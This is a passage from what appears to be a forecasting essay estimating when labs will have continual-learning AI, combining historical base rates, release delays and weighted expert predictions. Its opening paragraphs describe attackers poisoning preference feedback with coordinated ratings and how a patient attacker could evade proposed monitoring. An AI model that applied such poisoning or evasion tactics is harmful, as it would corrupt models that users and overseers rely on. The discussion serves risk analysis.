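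Hostile users can exploit the same process. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes attackers who coax a model into subtly biased answers and then give them a thumbs up. They may not need many votes. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites an experiment in which corrupting 0.01% of the preference data measurably changed a model's behavior, and larger models were not reliably more resistant. Cursor Tab handles 400 million requests a day, so 0.01% would be 40,000 requests, which a network of automated accounts could plausibly send.

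*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) proposes watching for ratings that arrive at fixed intervals, or for a sudden surge of top ratings from one region. A patient attacker could avoid both patterns. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) proves that checking each new task against earlier ones protects learning if the share of attacked tasks keeps shrinking. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who corrupts one task in a thousand indefinitely.

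Giving each customer a separate add-on limits both problems, because one customer's secrets or sabotage stay in that customer's weights. This is another reason to expect business customers to get the technology first. But separate add-ons would cost more to serve, and the model could no longer combine lessons from thousands of workplaces, which was much of the economic appeal.

### New base models

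An add-on trained for one base model may not work with the next. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested this on small models that run on a phone, by training add-ons on the way 19 people tagged films and then switching to a newer generation of the same model family. The newer models had fewer layers and a larger vocabulary, so the old add-ons would not load. A new model with a general add-on was 12 to 15 percentage points less accurate than the old model with a personalised one. Even when the new model had the same design as the old one, copying the add-on across reduced accuracy by 7 points.

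Retraining on each person's original choices fully restored accuracy, but it requires the phone to keep those choices. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues used the old personalised model as a teacher. It tagged stored film descriptions, and a new add-on learned to reproduce its answers. Accuracy came within 1.7 points of retraining. One transfer took 38 minutes on a phone and used 20% of the battery. The result is promising, but the task was narrow, with only 15 possible tags, and retraining remained better when the models had to write headlines. Nobody knows how well this method would transfer six months of experience in an office job.

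Transfers also cost money. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *ReLoRA* that retraining 2,000 add-ons would take about 8,000 hours of processor time. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is $16,000, but retraining them for a million users would cost $8 million with every new model. Their method starts from a mixture of the old add-on and the changes in the base model, and restores performance up to 8.9 times faster. The cost looks manageable for a large lab. The greater risk is that every few months customers lose what their AI has learned, and decide that written notes are more dependable.

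### Pressure to release early

A lab might charge thousands of dollars a month for a model that could learn a job, and any delay in releasing it would give competitors time to catch up. Customers already pay for partial versions. Inc. Russia reported in November that Trajectory, a retraining startup with 18 employees, had raised $45 million at a $300 million valuation. Its clients include Nvidia and the legal AI company Harvey.

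Competition may therefore lead a lab to release an early version that learns a little each day, forgets some of it, and can be reset. Such a product might not meet the release milestone's standard for learning and forgetting, but a lab trying to beat its rivals has little reason to wait until it does. The first product that a lab advertises as continual learning could easily arrive a year before the first one that meets the standard.

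Commercial pressure does not always lead to a quick release. Search Engine Journal reports that Google's paper on its sleep method had been public since September 2025, but by late October 2026 Google had not announced a product that used it. The method has worked only on models far below frontier scale, so this is weak evidence about how long Google would wait to release a method that worked on a large model.

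Labs can use a new method internally much sooner than they can release it. Their own programmers are unlikely to poison the model, the training data belongs to the company, and one set of updated weights can serve everyone there. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March, so its staff could have used the model for about seven months before the public did. California's law already requires a developer's published safety framework to also assess catastrophic risks from internal use, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A lab might keep the method private for longer if it was worth more as a research tool than as a product.

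### Secrecy and the rumour of January 2026

A lab could have a working method for months before outsiders know. In January 2026, a post on X started a rumour that continual learning already worked inside the labs. One reader took it seriously because the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had linked to it. Another replied that the account was notorious for making things up. A third argued that a lab with a full solution would be under great commercial pressure to release it, and guessed that the labs had made only partial progress.

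Suppose a forecaster thought there was a 5% chance that some lab had a working method, and that such a rumour was twice as likely to appear if one did than if none did. She should raise her estimate to 9.5% after hearing it. Eleven months then passed without a qualifying release. If she thinks a lab with the method would have had a 50% chance of releasing it by then, she should lower her estimate back to 5%. A rumour from an unreliable source should move a forecast very little, and the lack of a release is only moderate evidence that no lab has succeeded.

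Most of the comparison problems are dated by published results, so their durations already include any time when the solution was secret. The estimated date of the method milestone should therefore not include extra time for secrecy. But secrecy can shorten the delay between that milestone and a released model, because a lab that has used a method privately for a year may have a product ready when it publishes.

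### A delay distribution

The delay runs from the method milestone to the end of the 90 days of public use that the release milestone requires. It will therefore usually be at least three months, unless the lab releases its model before publishing the method. The table combines three possible situations, with weights and percentages that are judgements informed by the evidence above:

| Situation at the method milestone | Weight | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years |
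|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab has a product almost ready | 35% | 50% | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The lab still has to solve serving, testing and privacy | 45% | 0% | 15% | 60% | 85% | 100% |
| The labs hold the method back | 20% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 15% | 35% |
| **Combined chance of release** | | **18%** | **37%** | **63%** | **76%** | **87%** |

The median delay is about a year and a half. There is a 13% chance that the delay is more than five years or that no lab ever releases a model that uses the method.

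The top row has a weight of 35%. Three of the four earlier methods reached users almost as soon as they worked at full scale, which would suggest 75%, but none of them changed a model after its safety tests. The bottom row covers labs that keep the method for their own research, consider it too risky to release, or find that notes are good enough. A forecaster who expects notes to be enough could double the bottom row's weight to 40% and reduce the other two in proportion, which would lower the chance of release within two years from 63% to just under 50%.

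AI-assisted research might shorten the engineering work in the middle row, but it can't shorten the 90 days of use and may not speed up legal review or outside tests. The multiplier of 3 from the last section would therefore be too large for the delay. If a team reached the method milestone in mid-2028, the table gives a 37% chance of a qualifying release by mid-2029 and a 63% chance by mid-2030.

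## Weighing other people's forecasts by their track record

People at the labs may know of results that a count of past problems can't reflect, so a forecaster should use their opinions as well as the historical record. The weight given to each opinion should depend on what the person was predicting and how often similar predictions have come true.

### What the named forecasters predicted

Most of the well-known predictions date from June to December 2025, when Patel's essay had drawn attention to the problem:

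| Forecaster | Date | Prediction | Nearest milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel | June 2025 | Median of 2032 for AI that "learns on the job as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human" | Human-level |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | June 2025 | "50% by end of 2028" for the same event | Human-level |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Summer 2025 | "not as difficult as it seems" | Method, with no date |
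| Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI | October 2025 | "about a decade to work through all of those issues" | Human-level, together with other abilities |
| *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an essay | October 2025 | "a standard breakthrough away" | Method, with no date |
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic | December 2025 | "probably continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026 | Unclear |
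| Patel | December 2025 | "another 5 to 10 years of further progress" | Human-level |

Most of the dates are for the human-level milestone. The two statements about the method milestone describe how hard the problem looks but give no date. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* compared GPT-4 and GPT-5 across broad areas of ability, and long-term memory storage, which it also calls continual learning, was the only area in which both models scored zero. It predicted that ordinary engineering would close the other gaps, but that this one would need a breakthrough about as large as OpenAI's first reasoning model. It described the timing of this one as the most uncertain of all.

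Karpathy's estimate of a decade covers a list of weaknesses that also includes computer use and general intelligence, so continual learning could arrive well before the decade ends. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy had 15 years of experience with predictions in the field, and a decade felt right to him when he averaged his intuitions. Transformer reports that he has also said the field is "three or four or five" big papers away from continual learning. If those papers had to come one after another, two years apart, they would take six to ten years.

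Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave the widest range. He expected AI to learn as well as a human in five to twenty years, according to *2025 in AI predictions*, which collects dated forecasts and verdicts on earlier ones.

Several of these people have since changed their minds. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and thinks 2027 is plausible. In November 2026, he wrote that earlier that year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. His new date would also put the human-level milestone about two years before his old median.

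Kokotajlo has moved his forecast dates both later and earlier. In *AI 2027*, the scenario he co-wrote in April 2025, the leading lab updates its model's weights every day by early 2027. A reader's comment under *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* says he went on to work on a version with later dates, and quotes him giving "maybe like 8%/yr" for a new breakthrough, such as online learning, that would soon lead to superhuman programmers. That rate implies a 34% chance over five years, but it also covers breakthroughs other than continual learning. By late November 2026 he expected superintelligence the following year (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). In the same debate, he gave a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs better than any human expert before 2029, while Ege Erdil, a forecaster with later dates, gave about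 20%.

Patel and Kokotajlo now agree more than they did in 2025, but their forecasts are not independent evidence. Both reacted to the same year of news, and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, helped Patel research and write his November essay.

Amodei has also moved towards the view that continual learning may not matter much. In early 2026 he gave a 90% chance of what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre within ten years. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* summarises Amodei's reasoning as follows: in-context learning falls somewhere between human short-term and long-term learning, and the lack of human-style learning probably isn't an obstacle. His forecast is therefore weak evidence for an early method milestone, since a lab that doesn't think it needs a method has less reason to finish one.

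### How Douglas's prediction has turned out

With less than four weeks of 2026 left, Douglas's prediction looks wrong on any strict reading. Nobody has published a demonstration that meets the method milestone, and no leading model available to the public keeps updating its weights from use. Patel wrote in June that no model had yet learned different things for different users by updating its weights, and in late November was still talking about the basic learning capabilities that models lack.

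Douglas could reply that he said "satisfying", and that programming agents with good notes now satisfy many of their users. Mowshowitz expects notes to be enough, and predicted in February that this would be clear within the year. Whether notes are enough is still in dispute, and the modest gains in *Continual Learning Bench* don't settle it.

The miss should not count heavily against Douglas. He said "probably", and someone who gives 70% to each of ten events should expect about three of them not to happen. Anthropic might also have a method that it hasn't shown anyone, in which case he was right but outsiders can't check.

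The next such date is the end of 2027. In his June essay, Patel imagines an AI that by then works alongside someone for a week and gets a thumbs up or down. After a thumbs up, the base model absorbs what the AI learned. Patel offered this as an illustration of what continual learning might look like, and gave no probability. If each customer's weights changed only once a week, the product still wouldn't meet the release question's requirement of a daily update.

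### A small survey of safety researchers

A 2026 series of posts on continual learning includes a survey that put the question to AI safety researchers. Ten people replied, and one asked that none of their answers be published. The others included employees of METR and of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, as well as students. Every question was optional, and seven people gave a probability that continual-learning agents would be widespread within three years.

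Five of the seven respondents put the probability below 50%, and three put it below 30%, so the median was between 30% and 50%. The highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart, as they were on the survey's two other forecasting questions.

Some of this disagreement may come from the wording. The survey's informal definition required lasting updates during use, efficient learning of new abilities and no catastrophic forgetting. Two people complained that it seemed to exclude a model that writes skill files for itself, and another thought it too loose to support any prediction. One respondent suggested that continual learning might be much closer than the writers imagined, because agents inside the labs may already share what they learn through code and skill files. Another expected it to take 10 to 15 years.

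The writers called the survey fairly low-effort and said a better one would use a more systematic method, more people and more established experts. They also revised their definition afterwards. With only seven respondents, even a random sample would be consistent with anywhere from about 36% to 92% of such researchers putting the probability below 50%. The survey is still useful because it asked specifically about continual learning and set a deadline, and the answers don't support great confidence in either direction.

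### Forecasts that AI progress overtook

The best-documented test of AI forecasts is a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. It brought together 169 people, some of them experts in a relevant field and others superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of its 172 questions that have been settled. Four asked about AI results that arrived sooner than most participants expected:

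| What AI achieved | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

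Multiplied together as if the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures give about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But the results weren't independent, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have been wrong on all four. The table therefore shows something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones, and a forecaster should be wary of trusting a low probability more because several others agree with it.

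The participants overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost about $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

The institute later set up a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists and technical staff at leading AI companies. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter gave less than 30%, and another quarter gave more than 81%.

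OpenAI released a solution to one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. Specialists were as surprised as forecasters. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had never expected to see a proof of even a weaker version of the hypothesis in his lifetime, but OpenAI produced one in October. He called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking", as Hindustan Times reports in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

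The panel's median forecast was not simply wrong, since it gave a solution within 15 years a 60% chance, but the solution came surprisingly early, in roughly the first year. If the yearly chance had been constant, 60% over 15 years would mean about 6% in the first year. The experts probably expected the chance to rise as AI improved, in which case they would have put the first year even lower.

The panel also underestimated near-term progress. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a new OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was five problems out of 15 and that earlier models had already collectively solved three, so the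 jump was smaller than it sounds.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. Before the survey closed, METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also found, in the same survey, that the median expert gave an 80% chance of human-level AI before 2100 under a demanding definition. If it did arrive, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance that it would come before 2039.

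### Predictions that came too early

Well-known people in AI have often made the opposite mistake. Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Sam Altman thought fully autonomous AIs would join the workforce that year. In January 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy noted in *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* that neither had happened.

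Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He has since defended the prediction, saying that it came true inside Anthropic and that people read too much into it. Mowshowitz, who usually expects fast progress, still judged it clearly wrong.

*2025 in AI predictions* also records a forecast about continual learning itself. A commentator expected that within six months, research on models that learn while reading would produce a small model about as good as GPT-4 that constantly updated its weights. The collection marks this as false, along with a forecast that gave a 60% chance of one of OpenAI's reasoning models solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. The second forecaster was less than a year too early, while the expert panel's median was many years too late.

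These examples exaggerate how often optimists are wrong. According to the collection, people who make striking predictions about the near future mostly expect impressive AI, so there are few bold pessimists to check. Pessimists are sometimes right. For example, Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no single system would manage more than four of a list of difficult tasks by the end of 2025.

A larger group answering a fixed set of questions did better than the famous individuals. In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people, mostly young AI professionals, forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the forecasts were close on most of the other benchmarks but 20 points too low on a hacking benchmark. The group expected the combined yearly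 revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. People who expected AI to surpass human workers by 2030 did no better than people who expected it later.

Those forecasters could extrapolate existing benchmark scores for another year. Continual learning has few comparable scores, all of them recent, so the forecasters' success is weak evidence that anyone can predict when labs will have a stable method.

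The direction of the errors is more informative. Forecasters have mostly expected AI to solve problems with machine-checkable answers later than it did, and to take over whole jobs too early. Revenue is an exception, because it is a real-world result that grew much faster than they expected. If the pattern holds, expert opinion may be too late for the continual-learning method milestone, which is a set of tests that a lab can run and optimise for, and too early for the human-level milestone, which involves six months in real offices. *Understanding AI* similarly raises the possibility that the intelligence behind the Riemann proof might not extend far beyond fields like mathematics and programming.

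### Incentives and inside knowledge

Predicting imminent success helps lab leaders attract money and recruits. They also see unreleased models, so an outsider can't easily tell whether a confident date from them comes from that incentive or from what they have seen.

The expert panel's industry members gave forecasts much like those of its academics and policy specialists. Most of the panel expected far slower progress than the lab leaders, who were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. If the leaders' dates rested on knowledge that was common in the industry, the panel's industry members should have predicted noticeably faster progress than its other members. This is only weak evidence against the leaders having inside knowledge, because few of the industry members would have seen the most secret results.

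Some insiders claim to have inside information. According to Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026), Patel told an interviewer in October 2026 about an Anthropic employee who expected AI to beat humans at AI research within nine months. The employee cited inside information but refused to say what it was. Listeners can't evaluate secret evidence, but they can note the July 2027 deadline and use the outcome to decide how much weight to give the next such claim.

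Inside knowledge is also most useful for short-term forecasts. A researcher who has seen a promising experiment knows something about the next year or two, but very little about whether an unsolved problem will take five years or fifteen. Amodei's remark in 2025 that he had some evidence was informative about the state of Anthropic's research. More than a year later, it has lost most of its value, because a method that was nearly ready then would probably have appeared by now.

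Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more attention. Ali Behrouz, who led Google's work on layers that update at different speeds, had an interest in promoting it. But when an investor asked how far it went towards continual learning, he said it might be enough but he doubted it. Bing Liu, who had no stake in the method, thought it probably just made the model forget a little less.

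Forecasters can also have a self-interested reason to be cautious. A company that sells human forecasts, for example, has a reason to doubt that AI can replace them. This matters when deciding whether to ask AI systems for forecasts instead.

### Whether AI systems forecast better

By July 2026 several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a Forecasting Research Institute benchmark that mixes questions generated from data series, such as stock prices, with questions from prediction markets. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines several models' forecasts. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which depend more on judgement about one-off events.

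The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that superforecasters last answered the benchmark's questions in 2024, so the comparison with today's systems relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result for this reason. Good Judgment also found that language models did not match its forecasters in work for clients, though it sells superforecasters' predictions and admits that this evidence comes from a small sample.

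In four quarterly tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus, professionals also beat AI systems by a large margin on new questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that professionals still led individual systems in May, although the systems were improving steadily.

Even if AI has overtaken people since then, these contests can't show who is better at dating a research breakthrough five years away, because most of their questions resolve within weeks or months. An AI system's forecast of such a date will also partly repeat those of Patel, Karpathy and the rest, because it draws on their writing. A forecaster can sensibly use an AI system to look for missing evidence or to forecast the next benchmark score, but should count its date for the breakthrough as one more opinion.

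### Setting the weights

Forecasters can be weighted the same way as the 1989 and 2020 starting dates, by multiplying each forecaster's weight by the probability they gave to what actually happened. Suppose one forecaster expects fast progress, another expects slow progress, and both start with equal weight. The fast one gave a 70% chance that continual learning would be solved in 2026 and a 30% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of that year. The slow one gave 10% and 6%. The 6% comes from the expert panel, and the other figures are invented.

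| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Chance given to continual learning staying unsolved | 30% | 90% |
| Chance given to a Millennium Prize solution | 30% | 6% |
| Both multiplied together | 9% | 5.4% |
| Share of the weight | 63% | 38% |

The fast forecaster scored worse on the first question but more than made up the difference on the second. If she had given the Millennium problem 15% instead of 30%, she would have scored slightly worse overall. Two questions are too few to show which kind of forecaster to trust, and the 2025 survey showed no clear difference either. It therefore seems fair to give the same weight to people who predict early dates and people who predict late ones.

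The next step is to convert each group's forecasts into a chance for the same period, the five years to late 2031, assuming the yearly chance is constant. A median nine years away, roughly Karpathy and Sutskever's view, gives 32%. A 50% chance within two years, roughly Kokotajlo's view, gives 82%. A 40% chance within three years, near the middle of the researchers' survey, gives 57%. The expert panel's figures imply about a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2039, and so about 8% within five years.

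These percentages belong to different events, so each needs an adjustment before it can apply to the method milestone:

| Group | Chance of its own event | Adjusted for the method milestone | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early dates (Kokotajlo, Patel, Douglas) | 82% | 75% | 30% | 22.5 points |
| Late dates (Karpathy, Sutskever) | 32% | 45% | 30% | 13.5 points |
| Survey of safety researchers | 57% | 50% | 20% | 10 points |
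| Expert panel | 8% | 25% | 20% | 5 points |

The total is about 51%. The adjustments are judgements. The early group's figure falls because a lab could keep its method secret or find that notes are enough. The late group's figure rises because a working method should usually come before an AI that learns like a person. The panel's figure rises most because its definition of human-level AI is very demanding. The survey gets a modest weight because only seven people answered, and the panel gets a modest weight because it answered a very different question.

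Changing the weights moves the combined forecast less than might be expected. Raising the early group's weight to 50%, and shrinking the others in proportion, gives a forecast of 58%. Doing the same for the panel's weight gives 41%.

For the human-level milestone, the first column is a better starting point. If we exclude the survey, which covered a different question, the same weights give about 45%. That is probably too high, because predictions about whole jobs have so often been too early. A figure nearer a third would fit the record better.

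Other people's forecasts put the method milestone at 51%, well above the 29% from the historical record with the middle speed multiplier. These forecasts should get about a third of the combined weight, and the historical record the rest. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat simple rules that assumed no change or continued the current trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate, but even it didn't clearly beat the rule that continued the trend. Many of the early dates also rest on the argument that AI will speed up its own research, which the 29% already includes.

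### Widening the ranges

Timing errors are easiest to compare as ratios. If the yearly chance is constant, a 60% chance over 15 years implies a median wait of about 11 years, so the expert panel's forecast for a Millennium Prize problem was too long by a factor of about 11. The forecast of a solution in 2025 was too short by a factor of roughly two. Musk's forecast was also too short, by a factor of at least two that is still growing.

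A factor of four lies between these errors and makes a usable rule. If a forecaster gives only a median, an 80% range can run from a quarter of the median wait to four times that wait. This range would still have been too narrow to cover the panel's error, but an 80% range should miss one time in five, and famous mistakes are the most likely to fall outside it.

Karpathy's estimate of a decade, counted from October 2025, becomes a range from spring 2028 to 2065. Kokotajlo's median of the end of 2028, counted from June 2025, becomes a range from spring 2026 to 2039. Their medians are about seven years apart, but both ranges include every year from 2029 to 2038. The pooled opinion of 51% within five years implies a median of about five years and a range from early 2028 to 2046.

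Similarly, when a deadline is several years away, a forecaster should hesitate to give a probability below 10% or above 90% based on opinion alone. The superforecasters gave three of the four AI results in the tournament table less than a 10% chance, and all three happened.

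## Combining the estimates into a forecast and revising it

The illustrative example below combines the base rates, speed multipliers, delay distribution and summary of expert opinion. It gives the chance, as of December 2026, that frontier labs will have a stable continual-learning method by the end of each year from 2027 to 2035. Several inputs are judgements, and a reader who disagrees with one can change it and redo the arithmetic.

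### The method milestone by the end of 2031

The calculation is easiest to follow for a single date. The end of 2031 is about five years away. With the low, middle and high speed multipliers, researchers would complete 6.25, 15 or 50 years' worth of research at the old pace in that time. If *k* is that number of years, the semi-informative formula gives these chances of success:

$$P_{1989}=\frac{k}{60.3+k}\qquad\qquad P_{2020}=\frac{k}{29.3+k}$$

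The subscripts show the year from which the forecaster counts failures. As before, the 1989 version gets a third of the weight and the 2020 version two-thirds.

| Speed | *k* | From 1989 | From 2020 | Combined | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.25 | 9% | 18% | 15% | 25% | 3.7 points |
| Middle | 15 | 20% | 34% | 29% | 50% | 14.6 points |
| High | 50 | 45% | 63% | 57% | 25% | 14.3 points |

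The total of 32.6% assumes that the current approach can work and that labs keep trying. The estimated chance that the approach cannot work was 24% or 39%, depending on the starting date. The example reduces the total by only a fifth, to 26.1%, because the base rate already includes problems that stayed open and a different kind of network might succeed.

The other input is expert opinion, which came to 51% for the same period. With two-thirds of the weight on the historical record and one-third on opinion, the forecast is

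$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 26.1+\tfrac{1}{3}\times 51\approx 34\%$$

### Why the example averages

Averaging is usually safer than simply choosing the middle speed. In *Forecast combinations*, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) review more than fifty years of research and conclude that combined forecasts are on average substantially more accurate than their component forecasts. The idea goes back at least to Francis Galton, who found in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at an ox's weight was very close to the truth.

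The forecaster should average the final probabilities, not the multipliers. Using the average multiplier, about 4.3, would give 37% instead of 32.6%. Each extra year of research adds less to the probability than the one before, so the very fast case offsets the slow one less than the average multiplier implies.

The weights are harder to defend. Wang and colleagues report that equal weights often beat more sophisticated ones, because estimating weights introduces error. Equal weights for history and opinion would raise the forecast from 34% to 39%. The example still uses unequal weights because the experts' dates partly repeat information already included in the multipliers. Wang and colleagues also warn that combining forecasts helps little when the forecasts rely on mostly the same information.

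*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) distinguishes two ways to average forecasts. Linear pooling takes the ordinary average of the probabilities, while logarithmic pooling averages the logarithms of the odds, which gives very low probabilities more influence. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 50%, linear pooling gives 25.5% and logarithmic pooling gives 9%. For the 2031 estimates from history and opinion, the two methods give 34.4% and 33.6%, so the choice between them makes little difference here.

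Some forecasters then push the average further from 50%, which is called extremizing. When several people have different evidence for the same conclusion, their combined evidence justifies more confidence than any one person has. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves, for one common way of averaging, that a small push is more likely to help than to harm. Raising the odds to the power of 1.5 would lower the 34% to about 27%, but there is little reason to do so here because the experts' forecasts and the historical estimate are based on so much of the same evidence.

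### The forecast year by year

For the other years, the multipliers have to follow the acceleration as it builds. The middle multiplier rises by 0.3 a year, from 2.4 in 2027 to 3.6 in 2031, which keeps its five-year average at 3. The high multiplier rises from 3.6 to 16.4 over the same period and averages 10. Both stay level after 2031, and the low multiplier is 1.25 throughout. For expert opinion, the example uses a constant yearly chance for each of the four groups of experts, set to match the group's five-year figure, and then averages the groups.

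| By the end of | Historical record | Expert opinion | **Method** | **Release** | **Human-level** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 14% | **8%** | **1%** | **4%** |
| 2028 | 11% | 26% | **16%** | **5%** | **8%** |
| 2029 | 16% | 36% | **23%** | **11%** | **14%** |
| 2030 | 22% | 44% | **29%** | **16%** | **19%** |
| 2031 | 26% | 51% | **34%** | **22%** | **25%** |
| 2032 | 30% | 57% | **39%** | **27%** | **30%** |
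| 2033 | 33% | 62% | **42%** | **31%** | **35%** |
| 2034 | 35% | 66% | **45%** | **35%** | **39%** |
| 2035 | 37% | 70% | **48%** | **38%** | **43%** |
| Not by 2035 | 63% | 30% | **52%** | **62%** | **57%** |

**The release column** adds the delay to every possible date of the method milestone. A method that arrives at some point in a year arrives on average in the middle of it. Reading between the entries of the delay table, the chance of a qualifying release is then 18% by the end of the same year, 50% by the end of the next and 70% a year later. It goes on to 79% and 84%, and stays at 87%. The method has an 8.1% chance of arriving in 2027, 7.8% in 2028 and 7.0% in 2029, so the chance of a release by the end of 2029 is

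$$8.1\times 0.70+7.8\times 0.50+7.0\times 0.18\approx 11\%$$

The full calculation puts the median release in 2042. Adding only the medians gives 2038, which is too early. That sum combines the method's median date, late 2036 if the same trends continue, with the median delay before release of a year and a half. The difference comes mostly from the 13% chance that a release takes more than five years or never happens, which the example treats as never.

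**The human-level column** averages two cases, each with a 50% chance. If notes are enough, few past cases resemble the milestone, so the example uses the adjusted expert figure of a third within five years. If notes are not enough, it uses the release milestone's forecast, delayed by a year. The chances by the end of 2031 are 33% and 16%, for an average of 25%. The 4% for 2027 is probably too high, since a six-month trial would have to begin by the end of June.

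The forecasts have to be consistent with each other. For any milestone, the chance of meeting a later deadline can't be lower than the chance of meeting an earlier one, and a milestone can't be more likely than another one it requires. A model that passed the release test would almost certainly meet the method milestone too, so it would be inconsistent to give release by 2031 a 45% chance and the method by 2031 a 34% chance. The human-level figures can exceed the release figures, because an AI with good enough notes could learn a job without any change to its weights.

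The 1% for a release in 2027 is far below Manifold's 57% for weight-based learning by the same date. Much of the gap comes from Manifold's looser wording, and the rest is real disagreement with its traders, whose estimate dates from May. Still, a forecaster would do better to publish 3% than 1%, because the calculation doesn't allow for the chance that its assumptions are wrong, as they would be if a lab already had a product waiting.

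The 52% in the last row is the probability that the method does not arrive by 2035. It covers the possibilities that the approach being tried cannot work, that an agreement slows research, that labs are satisfied with notes, and that progress is just slow. A forecaster who spread the whole 100% over the years to 2035 would be claiming that nothing could delay the method past then.

### Which inputs matter most

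Changing one input while holding the others fixed shows how much that input affects the method forecast. Before any changes, the forecast has a median of 2036 and a 34% chance by the end of 2031.

| Input | Later choice | Median | By 2031 | Earlier choice | Median | By 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of research | low case only | 2045 | 25% | high case only | 2032 | 47% |
| Weight on expert opinion | none | 2045 | 26% | two-thirds | 2033 | 43% |
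| Chance that historical success rates don't apply | 40% | 2040 | 30% | none | 2034 | 39% |
| Ten-year base rate | 17% | 2039 | 29% | 40% | 2035 | 37% |
| Starting date | 1989 | 2039 | 30% | 2020 | 2035 | 37% |
| Which experts count most | half on the expert panel | 2038 | 31% | half on the early dates | 2035 | 37% |

Changing either the assumed speed of research or the weight on expert opinion moves the median by more than a decade. The choice of past problems made a large difference when each class was used alone, but it moves the combined median by only four years, because the forecast averages several classes and expert opinion has a third of the weight.

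A forecaster with extra time should therefore use it to study evidence about research speed. However, the ranking depends partly on how far each input can plausibly vary. Few people would give expert opinion no weight, so the second row slightly overstates how much that weight matters.

The medians vary much more than the probabilities. Between the low and high speeds, the chance by 2031 differs by 22 percentage points, while the median differs by 13 years. The yearly chance is low by the mid-2030s, so a forecast that is still a few points short of 50% takes many more years to reach it. Two people whose median dates are ten years apart may therefore disagree less than it seems about the next five years.

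The other two milestones depend on separate inputs. Doubling the weight on labs withholding the method lowers the chance of a release by 2035 from 38% to 32%. A forecaster who is 80% sure that notes are enough should raise the human-level estimate for 2035 from 43% to 48%.

### Bayes' rule

The better one possibility explains new evidence than the other does, the more that evidence should change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a lab has a working method, then sees a test result that is four times as likely if the method exists as if it doesn't. This factor of four is called the likelihood ratio.

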